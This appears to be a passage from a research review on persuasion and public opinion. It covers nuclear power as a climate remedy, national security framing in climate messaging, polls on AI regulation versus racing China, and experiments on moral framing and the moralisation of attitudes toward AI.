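British governments later gave the public a new reason to accept nuclear power by presenting it as a remedy for climate change, since reactors emit little carbon dioxide. *Acclimatizing nuclear?* describes the government's January 2008 decision to support new plants on these grounds as a dramatic U-turn.

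Bickerstaff, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2008), in *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate*, had already studied how people responded to this argument, using focus groups and a national survey. They called the typical response in the focus groups "reluctant acceptance". Participants still disliked nuclear power, but many became more willing to consider it once they discussed it alongside climate change. They also resisted having to choose between the two. One man in Norwich compared it to choosing between a head-on collision with a truck and one with a tree, saying the tree was possibly the better option but he didn't want to hit either.

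According to Pacific Standard's *Even With Climate Change, Nuclear a Hard Sell*, most people saw nuclear power as a more immediate and local threat than climate change. They also saw more benefit in the activities that cause climate change than in those that produce nuclear waste, which makes their resistance to nuclear power understandable.

Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008), in *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!*, used a major British survey to examine the reframing of nuclear power as a response to climate change. Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Nuclear Energy And Climate Change* (2006), which summarises this line of research, reports that many people who accepted new nuclear plants did so only reluctantly, and only if the country also developed renewable energy and other strategies. These people would count as supporters in a poll that offers only nuclear power or climate change,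 but might not in one that also offers wind and solar power. American voters' answers about a ban on more powerful AI similarly depended on the alternative offered.

British opposition to nuclear power declined in the 2000s. Support dipped only moderately after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and soon recovered. Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power as a response to climate change may be part of the explanation, but worries about energy security also grew in the same period. Bickerstaff and colleagues showed how people reasoned about the climate argument, but they could not show how many people it persuaded because they did not randomly assign people to hear it.

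### Raising fear and defeating a treaty

The climate argument for nuclear power and the official case against the ban treaty are both about a particular policy, while *The Day After* was not. A person who fears nuclear war still has to decide whether a given treaty would reduce the danger, whether other countries would comply, and whether something else would work better. A critic can succeed by raising a serious doubt about any one of these.

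People often already hold the doubts that a treaty's critics raise. Most Americans supported the nuclear freeze in 1982 even though they suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat. Emphasis frames can change how much weight people give to their existing beliefs, so criticism of a treaty may work by making an old suspicion seem decisive.

Critics also have more people left to persuade. Suppose 90% of the public already considers nuclear war a grave danger and 80% supports a treaty to prevent it. Another warning can frighten only the remaining 10%, some of whom already support the treaty, while criticism of the treaty can change the mind of anyone in the 80%. Support for AI regulation is similar, since almost all Americans want some rules but only about half want the government to write them. An opponent of a bill could accept that AI is dangerous and attack the agency that would enforce the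 rules.

The studies measured the effects of fear and criticism under very different conditions, so they do not prove that criticism is always stronger. The audience of *The Day After* heard from both sides before and after the film, while participants in the treaty experiment read only criticism. Criticism also failed to end majority support for the freeze, even though Reagan attacked it repeatedly and argued that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Americans had been hearing arguments about the freeze for years. Few could have known much about the ban treaty when they read the official case against it, which may have made their support easier to weaken.

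## Does presenting a risk as a national security threat win over sceptics?

Security arguments helped turn Americans against the nuclear ban treaty, and some supporters of regulation hope that similar arguments can work in its favour. In experiments, conservatives became more likely to accept that humans are changing the climate when a soldier called climate change a threat to the country, but they did not become more willing to support climate policy. AI is a harder case because opponents of regulation have their own security argument, that rules would help China win.

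### Why security might appeal to conservatives

Many American conservatives doubt climate science and dislike new regulation, but care about national defence and trust the armed forces. A campaigner who talks about flooded naval bases instead of polar bears gives them a reason to support climate policy based on what they already value. For example, Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) note in *A call to arms for climate change* that the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, flooded about ten times a year as of 2017 and could flood 280 times a year by 2050.

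*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) cites an experiment in which describing immigration as a security threat made people more willing to limit civil liberties. But a carbon tax, unlike limits on liberties, is not a familiar response to a security threat. Someone who accepts that climate change endangers the country may still need to be persuaded that taxing carbon would protect it.

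### Security messages about climate change

An early experiment, published in 2012, suggested that a national security frame could annoy the sceptics it was meant to persuade. According to the journalism website NewsLab, Teresa Myers and three colleagues gave articles about climate change to a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 Americans. Each article stressed the risks to the environment, public health or national security, along with the benefits of acting. The health article was the most likely to produce emotions that go with support for climate action. The security article provoked anger among readers who were already doubtful or dismissive about climate change.

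Anger does not necessarily mean opposition to a policy, and the reason for the anger is uncertain. Myers and her colleagues suspected that the messenger did not suit the message. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) explain in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* that sceptical readers may have resented academic researchers for making claims about national security. If so, the same argument might work better if a general made it.

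Singh and Swanson tested security messages with and without an official source. In March 2015 they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, and they analysed answers from 1,053 of them. Most read a one-paragraph news story about national security, human rights or the scientific evidence on environmental damage, while a control group read nothing. The security story predicted food and water shortages, disputes over refugees and a changing job for the armed forces. Half of those who read a story also saw its source, which was the Department of Defense, the UN refugee agency or the National Academy of Sciences.

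Participants then rated the importance of climate change policy from 0 to 10. The control group's average was 7.14, and none of the stories produced a significantly higher average. Among Republicans, stories with a named source lowered the rating by about 1.5 to 2 points. The largest drop followed the environmental story from the National Academy of Sciences, so Republicans were not reacting only to the security argument.

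The true drop is probably smaller. Each group had about 150 people, so if a quarter were Republicans, Singh and Swanson were comparing groups of fewer than 40. They also used 90% confidence intervals, which are looser than the usual 95%. When participants instead ranked climate change against five other global issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, the stories had no detectable effect on Republicans.

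"National security" can also mean several things. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry (2022) distinguished three arguments: global instability, threats to particular places, and energy dependence. The energy argument had the strongest effect, but it raised Republicans' scores on both of the study's outcomes and lowered Democrats'.

Democrats may have associated energy dependence with calls to drill for more American oil, which would reduce imports without reducing emissions. The same association could explain why the energy dependence argument appealed to Republicans. Republicans won over this way might therefore prefer drilling to a carbon tax. Gainous and Merry advise tailoring the message to each audience, but this is difficult in a national debate, where Democrats will also hear what campaigners say to Republicans.

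The energy argument may work better elsewhere. In a Finnish survey experiment, Ahonen, Leino and Tiihonen (2025) found that presenting climate policy as a route to energy independence made people more willing to accept it and more likely to think it effective. Finland has a long border with Russia, which used to supply much of its imported energy, so Finns may find the danger of dependence easier to picture.

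### Soldiers and generals as messengers

Motta and colleagues tested whether an ordinary soldier could persuade people when other messengers had not. In May 2019 they asked 1,702 Americans to read a short article. Four of the five groups read an invented opinion piece, attributed either to a climate scientist in *Scientific American* or to a soldier with ten years' service in *The Military Times*. Each author's piece had two versions, one about environmental damage and one about national security. The control group read about the history of baseball.

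The soldier's security article had a large estimated effect on the most conservative participants. Among those who read it, 38% thought that humans were causing climate change, compared with 16% of those in the control group, and 31% thought climate change was very or extremely dangerous, compared with 19%. But none of the articles changed conservatives' support for four climate policies, which included limits on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards for cars.

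These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that used answers from people of every ideology, not a direct count of very conservative readers. The result for danger also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The security argument may have added little to the effect of having a soldier as the author. In the model, the soldier's security article weakened the link between conservatism and disbelief by 1.63 units, and the soldier's environmental article weakened it by 1.35.

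Bolsen and colleagues tested more senior messengers in July 2018, with 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. One version warned of floods, droughts and wildfires, and the other warned that migration and disputes over land and water could lead to war. The appeal came from military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source. Because everyone read an appeal, the experiment could measure what a messenger added, but not whether the security argument worked on its own.

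Messages attributed to military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whether the messages were about war (p = .04) or the environment (p = .01). But attributing the message about war to military leaders did not raise support for laws to promote renewable energy. Attributing it to climate scientists lowered support (p = .04), perhaps because readers did not regard them as experts on war. Attributing it to Republican leaders may have raised support slightly (p = .08).

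Bolsen and colleagues compared each of four messengers with the unnamed source, for two arguments and seven outcomes, making 56 comparisons in the full sample. With that many, a few were likely to look significant by chance, so the findings about military leaders and scientists are worth testing again before anyone relies on them.

### Why the climate experiments disagree

The experiments used different arguments and speakers, and they measured different things.

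| Experiment | Security argument and speaker | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and her colleagues | Risks to national security, in a news article | Emotions | Anger among people who doubted or dismissed climate change |
| Singh and Swanson | Shortages, refugees and military readiness, with or without the Department of Defense as source | Importance of climate policy | No overall effect, but lower ratings among Republicans who saw the source |
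| Gainous and Merry | Energy dependence | Two measures of opinion on climate change | Republicans up, Democrats down |
| Motta and colleagues | Threats to national security, from a soldier | Belief, concern and policy support | Higher belief among conservatives, perhaps higher concern, no change in policy support |
| Bolsen and colleagues | Migration and war, from military leaders | Perceived threat and support for laws, among other beliefs | Higher perceived threat to security, no change in support for laws |

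The choice of speaker could explain the sharpest contradiction: a military source seemed to put Republicans off in 2015 but to persuade conservatives in 2019. In 2015 the Department of Defense was under President Barack Obama, a Democrat who wanted action on climate change, so Republicans may have associated its name with the Democratic Party. Motta and colleagues chose an ordinary soldier partly because readers would be less likely to suspect a political motive. They also expected a warning about climate change to be more credible from an unexpected source.

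Much of the remaining difference in results is explained by which outcome the studies measured. Military messengers changed what people believed about the threat, but did not measurably change what they wanted the government to do. Motta and colleagues suggest that this was because the articles participants read did not propose a policy. Bolsen and colleagues tested appeals that did propose one, and attributing them to military leaders still did not increase support for it. However, their comparison group read the same proposal from an unnamed source, so the result does not rule out Motta and colleagues' explanation.

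A simpler possibility is that a security threat suggests a military remedy. A conservative who learns that rising seas endanger naval bases may want the navy to build sea walls but see no reason to tighten fuel standards for cars. The four policies in Motta and colleagues' survey were all ways of cutting emissions, so the results would not have shown any new support for sea walls. The researchers acknowledge that their articles might have raised support for measures closer to the military's needs.

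### Two security arguments about AI

With AI, the national security argument may support opposing regulation as well as adopting it. Hostile states could steal powerful models or use them in attacks, which is a reason to make companies test and protect their systems. But if the leading country in AI will also have the strongest economy and army, any rule that slows American companies could seem like a threat to national security.

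Politicians often make the second argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in both countries. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described its appeal in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

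Most voters accept the premise of the security argument for regulating AI. In a poll of more than 2,000 registered voters published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, 76% thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States (MacKenzie, *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*). The group also found strong support among Republican voters for national security testing and independent audits (Rocco, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*).

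Most Americans favour testing whatever reason is given for it, so neither poll shows that the word "security" persuaded anyone. National security testing was the least popular of the AI Policy Institute's eight proposals for federal oversight, though its label may not be why.

Many Americans also accept the premise of the argument against rules, that American leadership in AI is important, though how many depends on the answers pollsters offer. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) emphasises that 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but 6 is barely above the midpoint, and only 56% chose 8 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that offered 3,488 adults verbal answers instead. In that survey, 43% called American leadership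 extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important.

Pew Research Center also found that 54% of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. This is a problem for campaigners who hope security language will win conservatives over to regulation, because conservatives are also the most likely to find the security argument against regulation convincing.

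Still, people can want American companies to lead without wanting to give up rules for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey gave high priority to human control of AI, while slightly fewer than half gave high priority to competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that put the two goals in a similar order, although the coalition of creative organisations that commissioned it wants more protection from AI. Respondents in such surveys can rate every goal as important, so their answers do not show which goals they would sacrifice for others.

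### Safety against the race with China

Polls that do mention a sacrifice get different results. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead.

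Only 37% of respondents did not see AI destroying humanity as a real possibility. If half of all respondents rejected a slowdown, then at least 13% of all respondents saw that possibility and still rejected one. This need not be inconsistent, since they may have thought that China would build the dangerous systems anyway, in which case the US would lose its lead by slowing down without removing the risk.

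Support for regulation was stronger in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. In March 2025, Change Research had found similar majorities for stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development.

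The wording could explain much of the difference between Politico's result and Change Research's. Change Research offered stricter rules, which people may want for many reasons, including privacy and protection from fraud. Politico asked about slowing down, which people have few reasons to want apart from reducing the risk. Someone who wants companies to protect personal data, but doubts that slowing down would prevent a catastrophe, could choose rules in Change Research's poll and reject a slowdown in Politico's. The polls were also five months apart and had different samples, so wording may not be the only cause.

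Mentioning China does not seem to be enough to divide the public. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A similar share, 80%, chose rules over speed in a Gallup question about a slower pace of development. But the Fox News question gave a benefit of the careful option without stating a cost, such as the chance that America might fall behind. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME, also found that 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach to a race.

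A poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy project, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. This support weakened when respondents considered the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI, but those who wanted rapid development remained a minority.

### Would an agreement with China answer the objection?

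Some people who object to regulation because of China support rules that bind other countries too. In tests of campaign messages, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their objection to rules that apply only to Americans differs from distrust of regulation and may need a different answer. Views on AI weapons seem to follow a similar pattern, since Gallup found that Americans' support for developing them depended on whether other countries did so first.

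A handful of participants in message tests can't show how common this view is, and polls on international rules have mixed results. In May 2026, 51% of voters told Fox News that the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, and 49% that it should act independently. Six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet in the survey that Rocco describes, Republican voters wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI. Republicans may dislike coordinating with other countries in general but trust their own president to make a deal with one rival. They may also have had different policies in mind, because a negotiation could be about winning concessions from China as much as about shared limits.

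An agreement on AI would also face the suspicion of cheating that Americans expressed about the nuclear freeze and arms talks, so its supporters would have to explain how to verify China's compliance.

### Experiments on the race frame

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading about a race with China changes people's support for a specific AI regulation. A researcher could test this by describing the same licensing law to everyone and randomly assigning each person to also read a warning about falling behind China, a warning about foreign theft of AI models, or no warning.

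The closest test is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Participants read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other included an appeal by Stephen Hawking to the common good of humanity. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

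The article in favour of racing made little difference to how much people agreed with military investment or cooperation. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, and the appeal to common humanity had no clear effect. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both investment and cooperation, and many saw no conflict between them.

This is weak evidence that the race frame is harmless. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars. The article in favour of racing therefore added an official's opinion to a frame all participants had already seen. The experiment also took place years before most people had used a chatbot, and none of its questions was about rules for American companies.

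Warnings about China can change opinions on related policies. In a September 2023 experiment, 3,335 Democrats and Republicans read either nothing or a warning that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies. The warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Whoever gave it, it raised support in both parties for a more assertive foreign policy, meaning higher military spending, less scientific exchange, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. None of these policies was a safety rule, but a public that wants to subsidise strategic companies might be less eager to restrain them.

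*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their personal data. This suggests that people may ask for less protection from technology when they think of it as part of a national contest. However, the experiment measured a personal choice rather than support for a law, and Americans might react differently.

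## Does moral language persuade, and does it make compromise harder?

Moral arguments against a technology can persuade people, but in the best experiments on the subject, practical arguments worked about as well. The moral arguments also led readers to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, and made them slightly less willing to compromise. This could hurt a campaign that needs to reach a compromise, though it could help one that needs to keep its supporters active.

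### How researchers measure moral conviction

Moral conviction is the sense that one's attitude to something rests on right and wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people directly. A common scale asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far their position is connected to their "core moral beliefs and convictions" and, separately, how far it is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong.

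A strong opinion can score low on moral conviction. An engineer may be certain that one reactor design is better than another, and care a great deal about the choice, without thinking it morally wrong to choose the other. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on how moral convictions differ from other strong opinions. People experience moral convictions as objectively true for everyone, and are comparatively unlikely to give them up because an authority or their friends disagree.

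Researchers can also look for moral conviction indirectly, by asking people who oppose something what would change their minds. They look for three signs:

- Consequence insensitivity: the person would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small.
- Quantity insensitivity: the person thinks that doing it a little is as wrong as doing it a lot.
- Universalism: the person thinks it is wrong for everyone, including people in countries where it is normal.

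Two people might oppose letting AI decide criminal cases for different reasons. One objects because the software makes too many mistakes. She would change her mind if it made fewer mistakes than judges do, and she can see why a country with corrupt judges might want it now. The other believes that every defendant has a right to be judged by a human. Only he shows the three signs: he would still object if the software improved, he considers even one such trial wrong, and he thinks a foreign government that holds such trials is violating its citizens' rights.

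The two methods can give different results for the same person. Someone who thinks it wicked for companies to risk everyone's lives for profit would probably score high on the two-question scale. But if the companies proved their systems were safe, that person might stop objecting, and so would count as sensitive to consequences.

### Moral and practical arguments against the same technology

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with Americans recruited through Prolific. The first (2,151 people) was about governments' crime-surveillance technology. The second (1,590) and third (1,015) were about companies' hiring algorithms.

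The control group in each experiment read only a neutral description of the technology. The other groups read the same description, followed by some disadvantages and a factual example. The moral messages about harm used words such as "misuse", "damage" and "immoral", and those about hiring algorithms also discussed bias. In the first experiment, another moral message presented surveillance as an intrusion on liberty. The practical messages described the technology as expensive and inefficient. Participants in the first two experiments had given their opinions a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

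The table shows the effect of each message compared with the control text, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 (p = .08) |
| 2, hiring | Moral | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3, hiring | Moral | −0.78 | +0.55 |
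| | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

An effect of −0.44 means that a randomly chosen reader of the moral message would be less supportive than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 62% of the time. These effects are large compared with those in the climate experiments. Most participants had probably heard little about hiring algorithms before, nobody presented the other side, and they gave their opinions straight after reading. The effects may have been largest in the third experiment because its participants had not committed themselves to an opinion a week earlier.

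Compared with the control groups, the moral messages raised moral conviction and the practical ones lowered it, though in the first experiment the drop could have been due to chance.

The third experiment also supports the idea that moral conviction is different from a strong opinion. The practical message made participants' views more certain (by 0.20 standard deviations) and more extreme (by 0.44), but less based on moral conviction. A campaigner could therefore persuade people to firmly oppose a technology mainly on practical grounds.

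Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for emotions that might explain the change. Moral messages made people angrier and more disgusted than the control text did, but practical messages did not. Disgust was associated with moral conviction in both experiments that measured it, but anger was in only one. Fear was not associated with moral conviction. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a warning about human extinction might frighten people without moralising their attitudes. An accusation that companies are gambling with other people's lives seems more likely to anger readers and so moralise their attitudes.

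### Moral conviction and compromise

Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, measured how much people moralised various political issues and whether they approved of compromise on them. In three studies, people with moralised attitudes were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them and give up material gains. The pattern also appeared on economic issues, not only on subjects people usually call moral, such as abortion.

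These links could partly reflect personality. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* presents evidence that some people tend to think in absolutes whatever the subject. Such people might moralise most issues and dislike most compromises, even if neither tendency causes the other. An experiment with random assignment avoids this problem.

In their third experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured compromise in three ways. They first described two candidates for mayor who both shared the participant's position on hiring algorithms. One would vote against any proposal that conflicted with that position, while the other would make concessions in return for gains on other issues the participant cared about. People who had read the moral message were more likely to support the uncompromising candidate than people in the control group (by 0.22 standard deviations) or people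 who had read the practical message (by 0.16). Support for the candidate who would make concessions did not differ significantly between the groups.

A similar question about two managers had mixed results. Readers of the moral message were less willing than readers of the practical message to work with a manager who would make concessions (by 0.25). They were slightly more willing than the control group to work with an uncompromising one (by 0.15, p = .049).

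The third measure was a bargaining game for real money. Each participant chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, after learning that their partner held the opposite view. The pair reached a deal only if both chose the same policy, and policies closer to the partner's position gave the partner a larger share of the payoff. Readers of the moral message offered their partners 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group did (p = .038). If you picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the moral message would be less generous about 55% of the time.

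This is weaker evidence against moral arguments than it first appears. Readers of the practical message also offered 0.06 less than the control group, so they offered only about 0.10 more than readers of the moral message. With around 340 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The game therefore suggests that a moral argument makes people less willing to compromise than no argument does, but it can't show that a moral argument has a larger effect than a practical one. The question about the uncompromising candidate is better evidence for that larger effect.

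It is also uncertain whether moral conviction caused the hardening. The moral message made the issue more important and central to people, and made them more certain about it. Any of these changes could make someone reluctant to compromise.

### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to moral values the audience already holds. Most research on it uses moral foundations theory, which identifies at least five bases for moral judgment: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals mainly emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do.

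In 2013 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that this difference helps explain why conservatives respond less to environmental campaigns. According to *Green and Good?* (2024), they found that environmental messages in newspaper opinion pieces and public service advertisements often relied on care, a value that appeals especially to liberals. They also tested messages about purity, which presented pollution as contamination and environmental protection as a way to keep nature clean. These messages made conservatives' environmental attitudes more favourable.

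Some later studies also found that appeals to conservative values helped. In one, the message presented protecting America's natural environment as patriotic. In another, such appeals worked particularly well when they came from a conservative source, which fits the experiments in which a soldier persuaded conservatives that humans are changing the climate.

But *Green and Good?* did not find a benefit for climate policy. The researchers measured the moral values of 715 American adults, then randomly assigned each person to read one of six short texts. Five of the texts, each just under 100 words, argued for climate action using a different moral foundation. The sixth contained only the opening statement that humans are changing the climate. Participants then rated nine policies, such as tougher fuel standards and higher taxes to protect the environment.

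None of the moral texts raised support for these policies, even among people who strongly held the value in question. The choice of text explained less than 1% of the variation in policy support, no more than chance would produce, while participants' own moral values explained 29%. But people who placed little value on loyalty or care found messages based on those values less effective than the neutral text.

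The study could still have missed a small benefit for conservatives. Only 37% of the sample was conservative, or about 44 people per text. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference between two texts is about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers suggest several other reasons for the null result. Earlier studies often combined several moral values in one message, and the 2013 study took place when climate change divided Americans less. Average policy support was already 5.14 out of 7, which left limited room for it to rise.

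In their first experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also expected moral matching to work, with the message about liberty most persuasive to people whose attitudes rested on liberty and the message about harm most persuasive to people whose attitudes rested on harm. Both messages turned people against surveillance, but the researchers found no evidence that matching made any difference. Since they had planned their sample of more than 2,000 people around this test, the result is stronger evidence against a sizeable matching effect than the climate study is.

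The effect of patriotic messages seems to depend heavily on the country. In a 2024 study, Katherine Mason, Madalina Vlasceanu and John Jost presented climate action as patriotic and necessary to preserve the American way of life. In the United States, this raised belief in climate change, policy support and willingness to share information among both liberals and conservatives. They found that similar messages in the 63-country experiment had a small benefit overall but appeared to backfire in some countries, including Germany. The different history of national pride in Germany might explain the contrast with the United States. But, as with the other messages in that experiment, some of the apparent differences between countries are probably due to chance.

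A campaigner could try moral reframing for AI, for example by telling conservatives that chatbot companies are undermining parents' authority. The climate results suggest that changing the moral value that a short message appeals to is unlikely to change many opinions on policy. But attitudes to AI are less settled than attitudes to climate change, so reframing may work better for AI.

### How moralised is opposition to AI?

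*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines whether moral reactions explain why some people reject AI even when it would help them. The researchers began with news headlines from 2018 to 2024, 69,890 of them according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Headlines about AI contained slightly more moral language than headlines about vaccines or genetically modified food. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

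Headlines may not reflect how readers think about AI, so the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents showed the three signs of moral conviction: they were insensitive to consequences and to quantity, and thought the rule against using AI applied to everyone.

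Moral opponents are thus a minority of the public, and for some applications a very small one. If 60% of an application's opponents would not change their minds whatever the benefits, they make up about 26% of the public when 44% of people oppose the application, but less than 4% when only 6% do. An early version of the paper, based on two studies, also suggests that the application matters. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four cases it covered: art, companionship and legal AI.

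People who moralised one use of AI also tended to moralise the others. The researchers found in their statistical models that a single underlying attitude explained the answers better than separate attitudes to each application. They take this as evidence of a general moral sentiment about AI rather than separate judgments about its risks and benefits, but a general distrust of technology companies might produce a similar pattern.

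The researchers then invited some participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Participants whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that people had adjusted their moral views to fit their behaviour in the task. The result still does not prove that moral conviction caused the reluctance, because people who disliked using computers, for instance, might have had both higher scores and less interest in AI.

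Opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views. The summary in Marginal Revolution goes further than the data when it concludes that if someone offers one weak reason after another for opposing AI, "You're watching someone feel." A person with four reasons for a belief can drop three bad ones and reasonably keep the belief because of the fourth. Survey respondents who say they would not accept AI even if it were safe and beneficial may not believe that it could be. Psychologists who have tested the origins of moral conviction also disagree about how much it depends on gut feeling. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt titled their review of two experiments and a field study *Attitude moralization: Probably not intuitive or rooted in perceptions of harm*.

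### Refusing to use AI and wanting to regulate it

None of the applications in the surveys was a catastrophic risk. Someone can find AI-generated art repellent and have no opinion about extinction, and a person who uses a chatbot every day may still want its maker to need a licence. The study of AI moralisation therefore provides little evidence about why people support regulation.

These must also be largely different groups. In the Gallup survey, 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security. Even if 44% oppose the least popular application, at least 53% must want rules without opposing it. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples, but the gap is too large for sampling to explain.

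People who worry about catastrophe and people who think a technology is wrong at any level of safety can favour different policies. Those worried about catastrophe have a reason to support licensing, since the conditions attached to a licence could reduce the danger. Those who think the technology is wrong don't have that reason, and may see a licence as official approval of something that should not exist. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, most voters preferred safety standards to a ban, but people who think AI is wrong in itself might not accept standards as a substitute.

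Campaigners against catastrophic risk may still want the support of people who object to AI art or companions, because these allies are likely to be committed. But if they dominate a coalition, its leaders could find it harder to accept a law that lets AI development continue under supervision.

### Is moralisation a cost?

Some psychologists regard moralisation mainly as an obstacle. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, argue that moral convictions can hold back society, and give the rejection of science and technology and political polarisation as their two main examples. (One of the co-authors is Feinberg, who helped develop moral reframing, and another is Yoel Inbar, who later worked on the study of AI moralisation.)

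Moral conviction can make compromise harder in a legislature, where most laws need votes from people who disagree about them. A licensing bill might pass only if it exempts small companies. A supporter who thinks any exemption is morally wrong may prefer no bill at all, and may vote against a politician who accepted the exemption. *Navigating the Double-Edged Sword of Moral Conviction in Politics* reports that moral conviction is also associated with hostility towards opponents, willingness to discriminate against them, and greater acceptance of vigilantism and violence.

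The evidence that moral messages cause such hostility is less consistent. In *Green and Good?*, matching a moral message to people's values did not generally make them more outraged at those who disagreed about the environment. The fairness message made conservatives less willing to associate with people who disagreed with them, but made the most liberal participants more willing.

Moral critics of AI may also lose influence by refusing to take part in decisions about it. Oldemburgo de Mello makes a similar complaint in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). Critics who will not use a system or discuss its benefits may find it harder to describe its faults accurately, and companies can easily dismiss inaccurate criticism.

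However, Kodapanakkal and colleagues acknowledge research that links moral conviction to political engagement, collective action and civic participation. Such engagement could be especially valuable for AI regulation, which has broad support but which few voters count among their most important issues. A campaign for regulation may gain more from making some supporters passionate enough to write to a legislator than it loses from making them less willing to compromise.

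The resistance to authority and peers that Skitka and colleagues describe can also help a movement. An employee who thinks it is wrong to release a product is more likely to resign, or to keep objecting after the chief executive disagrees, than one who thinks the product is merely a poor investment.

Moral conviction may also be justified, and psychological scales do not measure whether it is. A person shows all three signs that researchers look for if they oppose slavery however profitable it is, think that owning even one slave is wrong, and apply the rule to every country. Hardly anyone today would call this a failure of reasoning. Kodapanakkal and colleagues accept that entrenching an attitude may be a reasonable goal for someone who thinks the attitude is morally correct.

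In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that treating opposition to AI as non-negotiable could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what is known about the technology. The answer may depend on how AI is used. A right to a human judge is a plausible moral rule that would still hold if software became more accurate. The case against building dangerous AI depends on the danger, so its supporters should be willing to change their minds if the systems prove safe. But they can be open to evidence about the size of the risk and still refuse to accept a serious risk of extinction in exchange for jobs or tax revenue.

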